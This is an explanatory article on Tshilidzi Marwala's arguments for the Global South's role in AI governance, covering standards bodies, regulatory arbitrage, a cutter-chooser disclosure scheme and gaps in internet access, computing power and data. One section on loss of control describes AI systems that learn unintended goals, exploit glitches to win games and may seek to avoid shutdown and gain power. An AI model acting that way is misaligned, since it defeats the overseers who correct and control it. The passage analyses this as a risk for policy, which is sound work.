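# Tshilidzi Marwala on the Global South's place in global AI governance

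## Who Marwala is and what he has written on AI and the Global South

Tshilidzi Marwala is a South African engineer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who has headed the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and training institution, since March 2023. He argues that developing countries should help write the rules for AI, build some of the infrastructure it runs on and produce some of the knowledge it is trained on. If they only buy and use what others design, he expects AI to deepen global inequality. In *From Bologna To Africa, What Ant Colonies Can Teach Us* (2026), he wrote of institutions around the world taking part "not as spectators, but as co-designers".

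"Global South" here means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, taken as a political group. The name is only loosely geographical, since the group includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. "AI governance" means the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that decide how people build and use AI. It includes technical standards from engineering associations and safety policies that companies write for themselves. A country can therefore miss out on AI governance even if it is never shut out of a treaty negotiation.

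### Career and UN roles

Marwala came to policy from engineering. According to United Nations University's *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*, he took a first degree at Case Western Reserve University in the United States, a master's in mechanical engineering at the University of Pretoria and a doctorate at Cambridge. His doctorate was in neural networks, according to the introduction to a July 2026 interview, United Nations' *Tshilidzi Marwala*. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, underlie today's AI models. After a postdoctoral year at Imperial College and two years at South African Breweries, he joined the University of the Witwatersrand in 2003 and rose to full professor. He moved to the University of Johannesburg as dean of engineering in 2009 and was its vice-chancellor from 2018 until he left for the UN.

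In a 2026 speech, he described his engineering work as the study of systems under uncertainty: how to detect structural damage in aircraft, forecast failures in power grids, and get useful results from models trained on incomplete data. Incomplete data is also a recurring theme in his policy writing.

Marwala became the seventh Rector of United Nations University (UNU) in 2023, for a five-year term and with the rank of Under-Secretary-General (United Nations University, 2023). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed him from a panel of candidates that UNU's governing council proposed. UNU, which dates from 1975, is a network of research institutes with its headquarters in Tokyo. It had thirteen institutes in 2023, and in 2024 Marwala announced a fourteenth, in Bologna, for AI and big data. Its staff do research, train people and advise governments and the rest of the UN. UNU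 can make recommendations to the governments, parliaments and standards bodies that negotiate agreements, pass laws and issue standards, but it makes no rules itself. Marwala's articles and speeches therefore have the standing of expert advice, not UN policy.

In an October 2024 keynote, Marwala mentioned two UN advisory appointments, one to the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board and one to the high-level advisory body on AI. The UN's member lists confirm the first. *Scientific Advisory Board* (United Nations, 2025), a February 2025 overview, lists him among the fourteen members of the board, which advises UN leaders on advances in science and technology. He holds the seat because he is UNU Rector. The board's terms of reference (United Nations, 2025) reserve places for the Rector, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and several UN agencies.

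The membership lists do not confirm the second appointment. Guterres announced the AI body, a group of 39 experts, on 26 October 2023. Marwala is not in the list the United Nations published that day, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), or in its later list, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. There is a documented link through the United Nations University, which reported in 2024 that it had contributed research to the body's work.

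### From data to rules, 2023 to 2026

Marwala's early texts as Rector dealt largely with data. Within two months in the autumn of 2023, UNU published briefs under his name on synthetic data, semiconductor chips and the movement of data across borders. On 26 October he lectured on AI governance at UNU-MERIT, the university's institute in Maastricht, and Tammik (2023) summarised the lecture in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*. An AI system learns from records, so if the records about a group of people are missing or patchy, the system will be less accurate about those people or will discriminate against them. Marwala said that such gaps are more common in the Global South.

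He discussed two remedies. One was synthetic data, which computers generate to stand in for real-world data. He granted that it is less reliable than real data and that the same techniques produce deepfakes. The other was to let certain kinds of data, such as climate data, cross borders freely so that scientists can build better models. Both remedies concern the supply of data. In this lecture he discussed the Global South mainly as a place where data are scarce, and he hardly addressed yet who should write the rules.

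In September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that accompanies the broader Pact for the Future. They committed to closing the digital divide, meaning unequal access to the internet, devices and skills, and to strengthening the international governance of AI. The Compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding. It started the process of creating an independent international scientific panel on AI, to pool expertise on risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance inside the UN, in which every country is to have a voice. An appeal for support printed in the Daily Tribune (2025) called the Compact "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI".

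On 2 October 2024, ten days after the Compact was adopted, Marwala used it as an agreed text to argue from in a speech at a conference on electronic government in South Africa. The written version, *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), is probably the best short statement of his position at that time. It opens with the promise of AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the seventeen aims that governments set themselves for 2030, and quickly turns to dangers such as deepfakes that threaten elections and systems trained on skewed data that treat vulnerable people badly. He illustrates the problem of skewed data with his own work on speech and language technology for Ju/'Hoansi, a San language of southern Africa that has some tens of thousands of speakers and very little presence online, and that AI systems handle poorly.

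He then turned to the Compact and to his main claim, that the Global South must be "an active innovator" as well as a consumer. He told the conference that AI developed in the Global South for the Global South becomes relevant to its context and appropriate to its culture. His examples were water management in South Africa, personalised tutoring in Tanzania, cheaper procurement for Rwanda's health system, and credit scoring for people in Africa and Asia who have no formal credit history. To do more of this, he said, developing countries need access to technology and investment in the education of the young.

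The speech is about the "AI balancing problem", which in the written text is the question of how societies can push innovation forward while keeping human values, rights and dignity at the centre. Mackay (2024), in *Addressing AI bias a moral imperative, says Prof Marwala*, reported a fuller version from the conference. Marwala began by asking what governments are governing when they govern AI, and named data, algorithms, computing and applications. He then added the behaviour of the people and organisations that make and use the technology, and the incentives they face. To address incentives, he drew on mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interest produces it. In his view, values cannot be legislated, though transparency perhaps can. He said that progress has to be weighed against risk, and global governance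 against local, and that the answer lies in the "optimal combination" and not at the extremes.

He also wrote a 243-page book on the idea, *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the publisher's description, Marwala adds more pairs to the list in the book, including security versus transparency and self-regulation versus government control.

The balancing problem is a set of several trade-offs. An engineer looking for an optimum must first say what the system is for and how much each goal counts. In the keynote, Marwala names the goals but doesn't say how much each should count. That makes the keynote vague as a guide to drafting a law, but it also shows why the Global South's role matters. If there is no neutral way to weigh innovation against safety, or a common world standard against local fit, then a great deal depends on who does the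 weighing, and Marwala wants developing countries to take part.

In 2025 he wrote more about what Africa would have to build. In *Africa's Artificial Intelligence Future Needs Local Roots*, published in May, he calls data centres "non-negotiable" and treats them as the foundation for everything else the continent wants from digital technology. *A Call to Action on AI and the Future of Economic Governance*, published in June, describes an "AI governance paradox" in which those with most to gain from AI, especially in the Global South, often face the highest barriers to using it. By September, in *AI: A Ladder To Progress Or A Trap Of Division?*, he was proposing regional hubs where countries would jointly develop datasets and guidance on governance. He also wrote about work and labour law, including trade unions and the settlement of disputes, and articles in this field make up UNU's list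 of his publications for the first seven months of 2025.

Marwala's 2026 articles cover a wider range of subjects. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (6 March) discusses how the patchwork of national and international rules lets developers move to wherever the rules are weakest. *The Digital Divide Is Not Just Access. It Is Also Visibility* (10 March) recasts the digital divide as a question of whose knowledge search engines and AI systems can find. *Open-source AI and the Choice Before Us*, which UNU published on 25 June from a speech he gave at UN headquarters, distinguishes countries that merely adopt AI systems from those with the skills, institutions and infrastructure to develop and regulate their own.

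That last distinction is close to what he means by AI sovereignty, which is enough technical, institutional and regulatory capacity for a society to make real choices about AI. In both of the 2025 articles on Africa he had used the word "sovereignty" in connection with data centres, but in 2026 he treats hardware as only one of the things a country needs for it.

These steps mostly build on one another, and the concern about data remains throughout, but the problem changes. In 2023 it was that data about the Global South were missing or incomplete. In the visibility article, much of the knowledge exists, but search engines don't show it. The difference matters for policy because synthetic data might fill a gap in a dataset but wouldn't help an African university whose published research doesn't appear in any search engine.

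### What kind of texts these are

Marwala has published more than 25 books and more than 250 newspaper and magazine pieces, by UNU's count. Most of what he has published on AI and the Global South since 2023 is short and meant for general readers. Some of it began as speeches, and some of the articles on UNU's website appeared in the press first. *Resistance Is Futile* (2023), for example, is an edited lecture that the South African news site Daily Maverick ran before UNU did.

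In opinion pieces like these, Marwala makes many claims and cites few sources. In the June 2025 article he refers to an Oxford economist, the Brookings Institution, McKinsey and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI, but gives no traceable reference for any of them. The two March 2026 articles have no references. His policy briefs are more technical, and he wrote a few of them with co-authors, but the six on UNU's list all date from between September 2023 and July 2024. His more technical writing so belongs mostly to the period when data was his main subject. He makes his later claims, about fragmented rules and online visibility, mainly in the opinion pieces.

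Arguing in public is part of a Rector's job, so there is nothing improper in this, and a claim without a footnote may well be true. But Marwala has an interest in the outcome, because several of his proposals would give the UN, including UNU, more to do.

In the written keynote, Marwala estimates that AI could contribute to "134 targets across 79% of all SDGs". The 79% is a share of targets, not goals, since the seventeen goals contain 169 targets and 134 is 79% of 169. The figure comes from a study by Ricardo Vinuesa of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Mackay reports that the study also found AI could hold back 59 of the targets. The written speech omits this finding, and the first number alone gives a more favorable picture than the study supports.

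A slip like that does not invalidate the case for giving developing countries a say, but it does suggest judging each part of the case separately. The claim that rules written without the Global South are likely to serve it badly rests on reasoning, which could hold even if some of his figures are wrong. Other people have measured the gaps in access, computing power and data. Evidence on whether the remedies work can only come from places that have tried them, and his examples need the same care, since he gives no source or figures for any of the national projects in the keynote. If AI really has cut procurement costs in Rwanda's health system, that would be good evidence that AI can be useful in a poor country, but it would not show whether Rwanda needed a part in writing the rules, or its own data centre, to get the benefit.

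## The argument that developing countries must help write the rules

In October 2026, Marwala, in *The Future of AI Is Everyone’s Responsibility*, put the argument in its plainest form. A handful of companies and governments have most of the influence over AI. Silicon Valley shapes what the technology can do, Brussels increasingly decides which rules apply to it, and the consequences reach everyone. A technology that transforms humanity, he concludes, "cannot be governed by only a fraction of humanity". As premises and a conclusion, this comes to:

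1. A few companies and governments decide what AI can do and which rules apply to it.
2. Their decisions affect people everywhere.
3. People whom a decision affects should have a share in making it.
4. So people everywhere, including in the Global South, should have a share in governing AI.

Few people would dispute the first two premises. Marwala doesn't state the third, and it is too strong without some qualification. American interest rates change what it costs Ghana to borrow, yet hardly anyone thinks Ghana should have a seat at the Federal Reserve. He needs a reason why AI is different, and his article suggests two.

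One reason is that the people closest to a problem know things outsiders need. The article opens with volunteers replanting coral in Okinawa to illustrate this. AI trained mostly on data from wealthy societies may misread tropical farming conditions or work unevenly across groups of patients. This argument concerns the quality of the rules more than fairness, and a rich country could answer it by consulting people in poor countries without giving them any power. The other reason is dependence. Countries that rely on foreign models and computing can't easily refuse them, which strengthens their claim to a say in how the technology works.

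The usual case against wide participation is practical. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, favours inclusion but gives two reasons why rich countries might prefer to talk among themselves at first. Small groups of similar countries agree faster, and if only a few countries produce most cutting-edge AI, perhaps only those few need to coordinate. Both reasons fit some rules better than others. An agreement on when a laboratory must stop training a dangerous model mainly needs the countries that have such laboratories, but people who know how Ghanaians borrow need to help write a rule on how banks in Ghana may use AI to score borrowers.

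Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, adds that agreements made with the Global South would look more legitimate, and that richer countries could use the South's experience with informal economies.

Marwala proposes four principles for international AI governance. Inclusion means that governments, researchers, businesses, civil society, workers and local communities take part in setting priorities and judging risks. Adaptability means revising rules as the technology changes instead of leaving them unchanged for decades. Evidence means relying on independent scientific evaluation instead of hype or exaggerated fear. Coordination means common safeguards for human rights and accountability, with room for different development priorities.

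Each of these is hard to object to, but they can conflict. A rule takes longer to revise when more parties have to agree to it. Marwala's description of inclusion also gives nobody a vote, and he doesn't say who prevails when, for example, a government and its own workers disagree. He is clearer about common rules and local choice. He wants shared principles and safeguards that work together, "not uniformity at all costs".

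An invitation to help write the rules is of little use to a country that has nobody to send. This problem is close to the "AI governance paradox" in Marwala's June 2025 article for United Nations University, in which the countries that AI could help most find it hardest to use. Poverty explains both the need and the difficulty. A country too poor to have enough doctors gains more from a good diagnostic tool than a country with plenty, but it also lacks the money and staff to put the tool to use. Marwala was writing about using AI, but the same lack of resources makes it hard for poor countries to help make the rules.

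### Regulatory arbitrage and three remedies

In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, which United Nations University published in March 2026, Marwala gives rich countries their own reason to care whether developing countries help write the rules. He compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. AI rules today are a patchwork with three layers.

At the international level, the UN, the G20 group of large economies and the G77 group of developing countries agree on principles. They have legitimacy but can't enforce much. National governments make binding law, but their approaches differ. The European Union has its comprehensive AI Act, the United States is more flexible, and China fits AI into its wider system of state oversight. Technology companies and standards bodies form the third layer and move fastest. Marwala thinks an update on GitHub,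 a site where programmers share code, or a safety protocol at one major laboratory can influence AI development sooner than a treaty that took years to negotiate.

These layers develop separately, which leaves gaps. If one country demands expensive stress tests and another doesn't, a developer can move its work to the second. Avoiding safety rules then becomes a competitive advantage, and Marwala fears a race to the bottom. Fragmented rules also favour the largest firms, because they can pay lawyers to handle dozens of legal systems and a startup can't. And countries may be slow to adopt AI that was built under rules they don't trust.

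Marwala names no developer that has moved to escape regulation. How easily one could do so depends on what the rule covers. If a rule applies only to training within a country, a developer can easily avoid it by training elsewhere. But the EU's AI Act also covers systems that foreign companies sell in the EU, so a developer that leaves Europe must still comply to sell there. The people most exposed to arbitrage are therefore those in countries that have no such law, or whose markets are too small for a developer to mind losing. Many of those countries are poor, which supports Marwala's argument. But a poor country may also want lax rules because they could attract investment. A seat in the negotiations gives it a chance to ask for something in return for stricter rules, though the temptation to keep them lax remains.

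He considers a single global AI regulator unlikely, since AI matters too much geopolitically for states to give up control of it. What he thinks feasible is regulatory interoperability, which means getting different countries' rules to work together. He has three remedies:

- Governments agree on core safety standards and recognise each other's certificates, so that a system that passes in one country need not start again in the next.
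- National laws follow international technical standards, particularly ISO's. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies.)
- Developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model, and need one to enter a market.

Of the remedies, the passport deals most directly with arbitrage, because it applies wherever a developer sells, regardless of where the developer is based. But if a country with a small market asked for a passport, a large developer might skip that country, so small countries would do better to demand one jointly.

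He cites shipping containers and the Basel Accords on bank regulation as precedents for this kind of coordination. Central bankers from a small group of rich countries set up the Basel committee in 1974, and it admitted Brazil, China and India only in 2009. By then many non-member countries had already adopted its rules. Basel is good evidence that regulators can align their rules, but for most of its history they did so without including developing countries in the way Marwala wants.

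### Who takes part in ISO's AI committee

Aligning national law with ISO standards is the easiest of the three remedies to test, because the standards already exist. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists would struggle to write its own rules on auditing or impact assessment, but it can save a great deal of work by passing a law that refers to ISO's. It would then be enforcing rules that other people wrote. According to *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, countries that take little part in writing digital standards risk technological lock-in and less room to set their own policy.

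Who sets the standard hardly matters for shipping containers, since one length is about as good as another. AI standards involve more judgment. A 2024 ISO standard covers the treatment of "unwanted bias" in machine learning. Somebody has to decide which biases are unwanted, and a committee of Europeans and Americans might never think of caste.

Marwala warns that without broad representation in standards bodies, technical norms may reflect the priorities of only a few. He wants countries to recognise certificates based on standards from "inclusive organizations like ISO", a phrase that implies ISO is already inclusive.

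ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) puts its membership at 75 national standards bodies, about 15% more than a year earlier. Only the 49 participating members can vote; the other 26 are observers. A third of all members come from developing countries.

The plan gives that share without listing the countries, but it mentions a few. China leads the working group on computational approaches, India has hosted a full meeting in Delhi, and a South African co-leads the group on natural language processing. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), listed Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa among 25 participating members at its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo, with Peru as an observer. Belonging to the parent committee doesn't prove that a country works on AI standards, and these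 are mostly large countries that are well able to promote their interests elsewhere.

Developing countries make up a third of the members, which is a real presence but well short of their share of the world's population. *Who Writes the Rules?*, from the World Bank Group's WBG Institute, puts that share at roughly seven of the world's eight billion people. Their share of the leadership is smaller still, with 17 of the 19 posts in the plan's list of officers belonging to people from rich countries and the other two to the Chinese and South African officers. ISO lists an American secretariat and an American chair, whose term runs to the end of 2027. The outside organisations that work with the committee include the European Commission and the European Parliament, but no regional body from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

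Ireland holds four of the 19 posts, as many as the United States. A country doesn't need to be big to have influence in SC 42, then. It needs experts with the time to do the work, and employers or governments willing to pay for it. Figures for standards work as a whole, from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), fit that explanation. They are averages per country for 2024:

| Income group | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent to ISO committee meetings |
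|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 14 |
| Upper-middle | 125 | 65 |
| High | 228 | 525 |

A typical rich country sends about two delegates to each committee it joins, while a typical low-income country sends about one delegate for every two committees. Membership figures, such as the one third for SC 42, therefore probably overstate how much poor countries contribute.

Several organisations are trying to change this. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) mentions ISO funding for delegates from developing countries, partnerships between standards bodies in rich and poor countries, and online meetings that save on travel. About half of the attendees at SC 42's full meetings already join online. When Singapore hosted the committee in April 2026, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*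 announced a workshop for standards bodies and policy makers from 15 countries, and separate training for South-East Asian states. Workshops like these teach people to use the standards rather than to help write them.

The World Bank's *International standards proliferate, reshaping global economy* (2025) recommends that countries "adapt, align, author" in that order. The least developed countries first adapt international standards to local conditions. As countries develop, they align with the international standards and then help write them. This sequence fits poorly with Marwala's first remedy, because a certificate based on a locally adapted standard may not satisfy a regulator abroad.

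A country that adopts a standard also has to check that companies meet it. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 accredited auditors for all ISO standards, compared with 12,000 in Germany, according to the World Bank. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard for AI management, covers how an organisation manages its AI but doesn't show that a particular model is safe. A small regulator that relied on it would know that a developer has sensible procedures, but would still have to find out whether the product works on its own population.

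### The cutter-chooser rule

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, so a regulator has to get them to disclose risks they would rather hide. In United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance*, also from March 2026, Marwala suggests borrowing a rule for dividing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses first. The cutter expects to be left with the smaller piece and therefore cuts evenly. The rule is a good example of mechanism design because the result is fair even if nobody is generous.

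In Marwala's version, the developer is the cutter. It discloses its training data, possible biases, safety limits and operating risks, and proposes ways to test the system. The regulator is the chooser and picks the strictest or most revealing test. Marwala argues that because the developer knows this will happen, it has a reason to be accurate from the start.

The analogy is incomplete because the person choosing cake can see all of it, while a regulator may see only the tests that the developer puts forward. Suppose the regulator can choose only from the developer's list, and a strict test would cost the developer 10, counting fees, delay and the repairs it would force, while a weak test would cost 2. If the developer lists both, the regulator picks the strict one. The developer therefore does best by listing only the weak test, which the regulator then has to pick.

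A penalty for omissions can change this. Say the regulator has a 20% chance of noticing that the strict test is missing, and fines the developer when it does. Leaving the test out now costs 2 plus, on average, a fifth of the fine, while honesty still costs 10. Honesty is cheaper only if the fine exceeds 40. In general, the fine must exceed the saving from the weak test, here 8, divided by the chance of detection. It must exceed 16 if the chance is 50%, and 160 if it is 5%.

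Marwala is unclear about which version he means. In one sentence regulators choose tests "independently", and in another they choose "among the available options". If regulators can impose any test, a developer can no longer protect itself by offering a short list. But it can still conceal a risk that would have led the regulator to impose a particular test, so its incentive is now to leave risks out of its disclosures rather than tests off its list. Marwala writes that a developer who understates a risk is more likely to face tighter oversight, but that follows only if somebody finds out, and he gives no way of detecting omissions and no penalty for them.

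In the example, the chance of detection reflects the regulator's skill. Its staff need to know which tests exist for a given kind of model, notice when an important one is missing, judge which is the most revealing, and run it or check the results. The less of this they can do, the bigger the fine has to be, and a poor country may struggle to collect a big fine from a foreign multinational. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. A shared testing centre would make more sense for such countries than a cutter-chooser scheme in each.

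Marwala also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tries out a product on real users under supervision and gets limited legal protection in return for openness. In the example, legal protection worth more than 8 to the developer would be enough of a reward to make the strict test worth taking, even without a fine. The regulator would still have to be able to tell a strict test from a lenient one.

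### Inequality or loss of control

In the June 2025 article, Marwala also considers which dangers the rules should deal with first. He quotes Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, who warns against fixating on the technical problem of controlling AI and says the pressing problem is "humans versus humans in the wake of AI". Marwala concludes that governance should be designed above all to limit inequality, prevent instability and share out the benefits. He doesn't deny that control matters, writing that the challenge lies "not in merely controlling advanced AI".

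The order of priorities affects what a developing country would ask for. If inequality comes first, it might ask for computing power, training and better data about its own people. If loss of control comes first, it would want independent tests and limits on what laboratories may build.

Abungu and his co-authors think the Global South should worry about both. Writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, they use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They discuss six risks. Automation could lead companies to bring work home, removing the advantage of cheap labour on which many poor countries have built their exports. AI could also make armed conflicts deadlier, help authoritarian rulers stay in power, manipulate people on a new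 scale, and deepen the dominance of Western culture. The sixth risk is that systems pursuing their own goals could cause mass death.

The first five largely belong to the problem Carvalho raises, since they mostly involve what people do to each other with AI. Abungu and colleagues argue that more capable systems make all five worse, and that weak institutions and recurring wars leave many countries in the Global South badly exposed. Marwala agrees with them on these points.

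The sixth is different in kind. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they approve of. They can't specify exactly what they want, and human evaluators sometimes reward the wrong thing, so a system may learn a goal that nobody intended. A very capable system with such a goal could have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources and power. The paper's direct evidence is small in scale, such as game-playing programs that won by exploiting glitches, and the claim that this problem could lead to catastrophe is an argument about future systems. If the argument is right, the catastrophe could happen however fairly people have shared out the benefits.

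South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has raised the same worry. He told the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes South Africa, that AI developers themselves were warning of systems that may become "difficult for human beings to control". He backed external audits and government oversight of AI companies, SAnews reported in *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He also proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, with compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as capabilities grow.

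Ramaphosa was passing on the developers' warnings, so his speech isn't further evidence for them, but it shows that at least one government in the Global South won't leave the subject to the countries that build the most powerful systems. In the same proposal he asked for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity, and apparently saw no need to choose between the two problems. A shared evaluation body could also supply some of the testing skill that the cutter-chooser scheme assumes.

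The argument for small groups is strongest for loss of control, because few companies and governments could prevent it. But it is also the risk that countries outside the group can do least about on their own. Abungu and colleagues point out that a government can't reliably block software that its citizens reach over the internet, and that the data centres running it may be abroad. They therefore advise developing countries to set up expert groups on highly capable AI and to form coalitions that put pressure on the leading companies and Western governments now, while the systems are still being developed.

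## What measurements show about access, computing power and data

Marwala also wants developing countries to build some of AI's infrastructure and produce some of its knowledge. That argument depends on how far behind these countries are and which gaps matter most, but some of the figures he uses are older than they appear.

### Economic gains and development goals

In a June 2025 article for United Nations University, Marwala credited the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, with a forecast that AI could add US$15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Only US$1.2 trillion of that, or 7.6%, would go to Africa, Oceania and parts of Asia. Both figures come from the consulting firm PwC, which published the larger one in June 2017, according to The Global Treasurer's *PwC sees AI boosting global growth* (2017), more than five years before ChatGPT existed. BusinessDay, a Nigerian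 newspaper, reported the smaller one as 5.6% of the region's output.

A region with a small economy will get a small share of any worldwide gain, so the 7.6% should be compared with the region's share of world output, which PwC's figures imply is about 19%. PwC expected AI to raise world output by 14%. If the region's output rose at the same rate, it would gain about $3 trillion. The forecast gives it two-fifths of that amount.

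That is still a big shortfall, but PwC partly assumed it. Financier Worldwide's *AI to drive GDP growth* attributes the low figures for Africa and Latin America to the slower AI adoption that PwC forecast there. Because the forecast estimates what slow adoption would cost, it can't also be evidence that adoption will be slow.

The figure's meaning has also changed as people repeated it. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) attributes the whole $1.2 trillion to Africa and puts it at about 6% of African GDP. That would make Africa's economy about $20 trillion, which is several times its real size.

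PwC (2025) published a newer forecast that April, before Marwala's article appeared. In its best case, AI raises world output by 15 percentage points over a decade and Africa's by 4.9, IT-Online reported. If trust and cooperation are weaker, the worldwide gain falls to 8% or even 1%, according to ITWeb. The newer figures would have supported Marwala's argument equally well, since Africa still gains only about a third as much as the world does.

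Marwala's other headline number, the 134 development targets that AI could help in his 2024 keynote, comes from expert judgement. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Vinuesa and colleagues had experts agree on which targets AI could help, and on the 59 it could hinder. Since there are 169 targets in total, at least 24 must be on both lists. The count includes possible effects of any size and doesn't measure what AI has already done.

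Marwala has since become more careful about this. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own*, published by United Nations University in June 2026, he pointed out that software that forecasts water demand can also help a utility decide who gets less water in a drought. The rules for sharing the water determine whether that helps or harms a development goal.

### Internet access and use of AI

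Articles on AI and inequality often mention that two-thirds of the world's school-age children have no internet at home. UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, published this figure on 1 December 2020. UNICEF's *Two thirds of the world’s school-age children have no internet access* (2020) puts the number at 1.3 billion children aged 3 to 17. CIO Africa's *AI widens digital divide leaving children behind* still presents the figure as current. The figure covers only home access, so it includes children who go online at school.

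ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet, up from 74% in 2025. Two billion don't. The averages for rich and poor countries are far apart, as Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua:

| Share of people who | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| use the internet | 93% | 32% |
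| own a mobile phone (aged 10 and over) | over 95% | 57% |
| live within 5G coverage | 86% | 4% |

Most people who are offline live in places with mobile coverage. Worldwide, 97% of people have at least 3G coverage and 24% are offline, so at least 21%, or about 1.7 billion people, have coverage but are offline. Some of them are small children. For the rest, the obstacle is more likely to be the price of a phone or data, or a lack of skills, than network coverage. Brookings reports that across 15 African countries, only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 have basic computer skills.

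*The world needs an International Decade for Data* (Marwala and Passarelli, 2024) puts internet use in the least developed countries at 20%. This figure was probably some years old too, since it appears beside one for 2020. The least developed countries aren't exactly the same group as the low-income countries, but the 32% for low-income countries in 2026 suggests that the gap is narrowing slowly.

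The gap in AI use looks smaller. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI tools, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, according to Microsoft figures cited by Brookings. These figures make the North's rate 1.75 times the South's, although Khalid (2026) wrote in *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* that it was more than double. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a question counts the same in these figures as a programmer who works with AI all day, so the gap in how much people get out of AI may well be larger.

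### Computing power

AI models need large numbers of specialised chips for training and for answering users. According to Brookings, only 32 countries host data centres built for this, and Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. The figure of 32 comes from researchers at Oxford University, who counted the countries where large cloud companies rent out AI chips. The count shows where a startup can rent computing power, but it leaves out machines that universities and governments run for themselves. It also treats a country with one small site the same as a country with dozens.

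China Daily put Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity, counting all types, at under 1% in 2025, though the continent has 18% of the world's people. The gap is likely to grow in absolute terms, because about three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

Marwala made his full case for local data centres in May 2025. He distinguishes edge AI, which runs on phones or on devices in clinics and on farms, from cloud AI, which does the heavy computing in a data centre. Much of Africa's data travels to servers in Europe or America and back. He argues that local data centres would make services faster and cheaper, keep sensitive records under local law, keep systems running when a cable breaks, and create skilled jobs.

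Speed is the easiest of these to check. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a 10,000-kilometre cable adds about 100 milliseconds to each round trip. A surgeon operating a robot from a distance would notice that delay. Someone making a mobile payment might notice it too if the phone and the server had to exchange ten messages one after another, which would add about a second. The delay matters much less for a chatbot, which often takes several seconds to write an answer, or for checking whether a field is drying out, which happens far more slowly.

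Marwala's examples are telemedicine, mobile payments, irrigation and emergency services, but only some of them gain much. Edge AI can also handle many urgent decisions without a data centre nearby.

Resilience is a better argument for local data centres, though it depends on the electricity supply. A hospital whose records are stored in the same city can keep working when an undersea cable breaks. But a local data centre is exposed to local power cuts, and only about 43% of Africans have reliable power, according to China Daily. Data centres also compete with other users for electricity, and Brookings reports that they use 20% of Ireland's. Marwala proposes running them on Africa's solar, wind and hydroelectric power, which could work well in a country with plenty of spare renewable power but badly in one that already rations electricity.

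The strongest objection is that storing data locally doesn't give a country exclusive control over it if a foreign company runs the data centre. Foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, according to Moloto's *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (2026). If an American company builds a data centre in Johannesburg, South Africa can inspect the building and tax the company, but American courts can still order the company to hand over the records under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that covers data held abroad. The subtitle of JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) makes a similar point, that infrastructure isn't enough without law.

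The Tony Blair Institute argues in *Sovereignty in the age of AI* that no country can claim complete self-sufficiency in AI. Ahiabenu, a Ghanaian technology consultant, recommends that countries aim for "strategic AI autonomy" instead of full sovereignty. In practice, that means choosing which dependencies to accept.

### Models that a country can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and adapt the model. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. A three-month lag hardly matters for tutoring or medical triage.

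On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The withdrawal illustrates the difference between closed and downloadable models. If Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, an American hospital lost access just as a Kenyan one did, so the North wasn't necessarily cutting off the South, although the American hospital could complain to its US senator.

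The interruption lasted only 19 days, but it still supports Marwala's worry about dependence. It is a stronger argument for downloadable models than for data centres, because a developer still controls a closed model that runs in a Nairobi data centre, but nobody can recall a copy that a Kenyan university has already downloaded.

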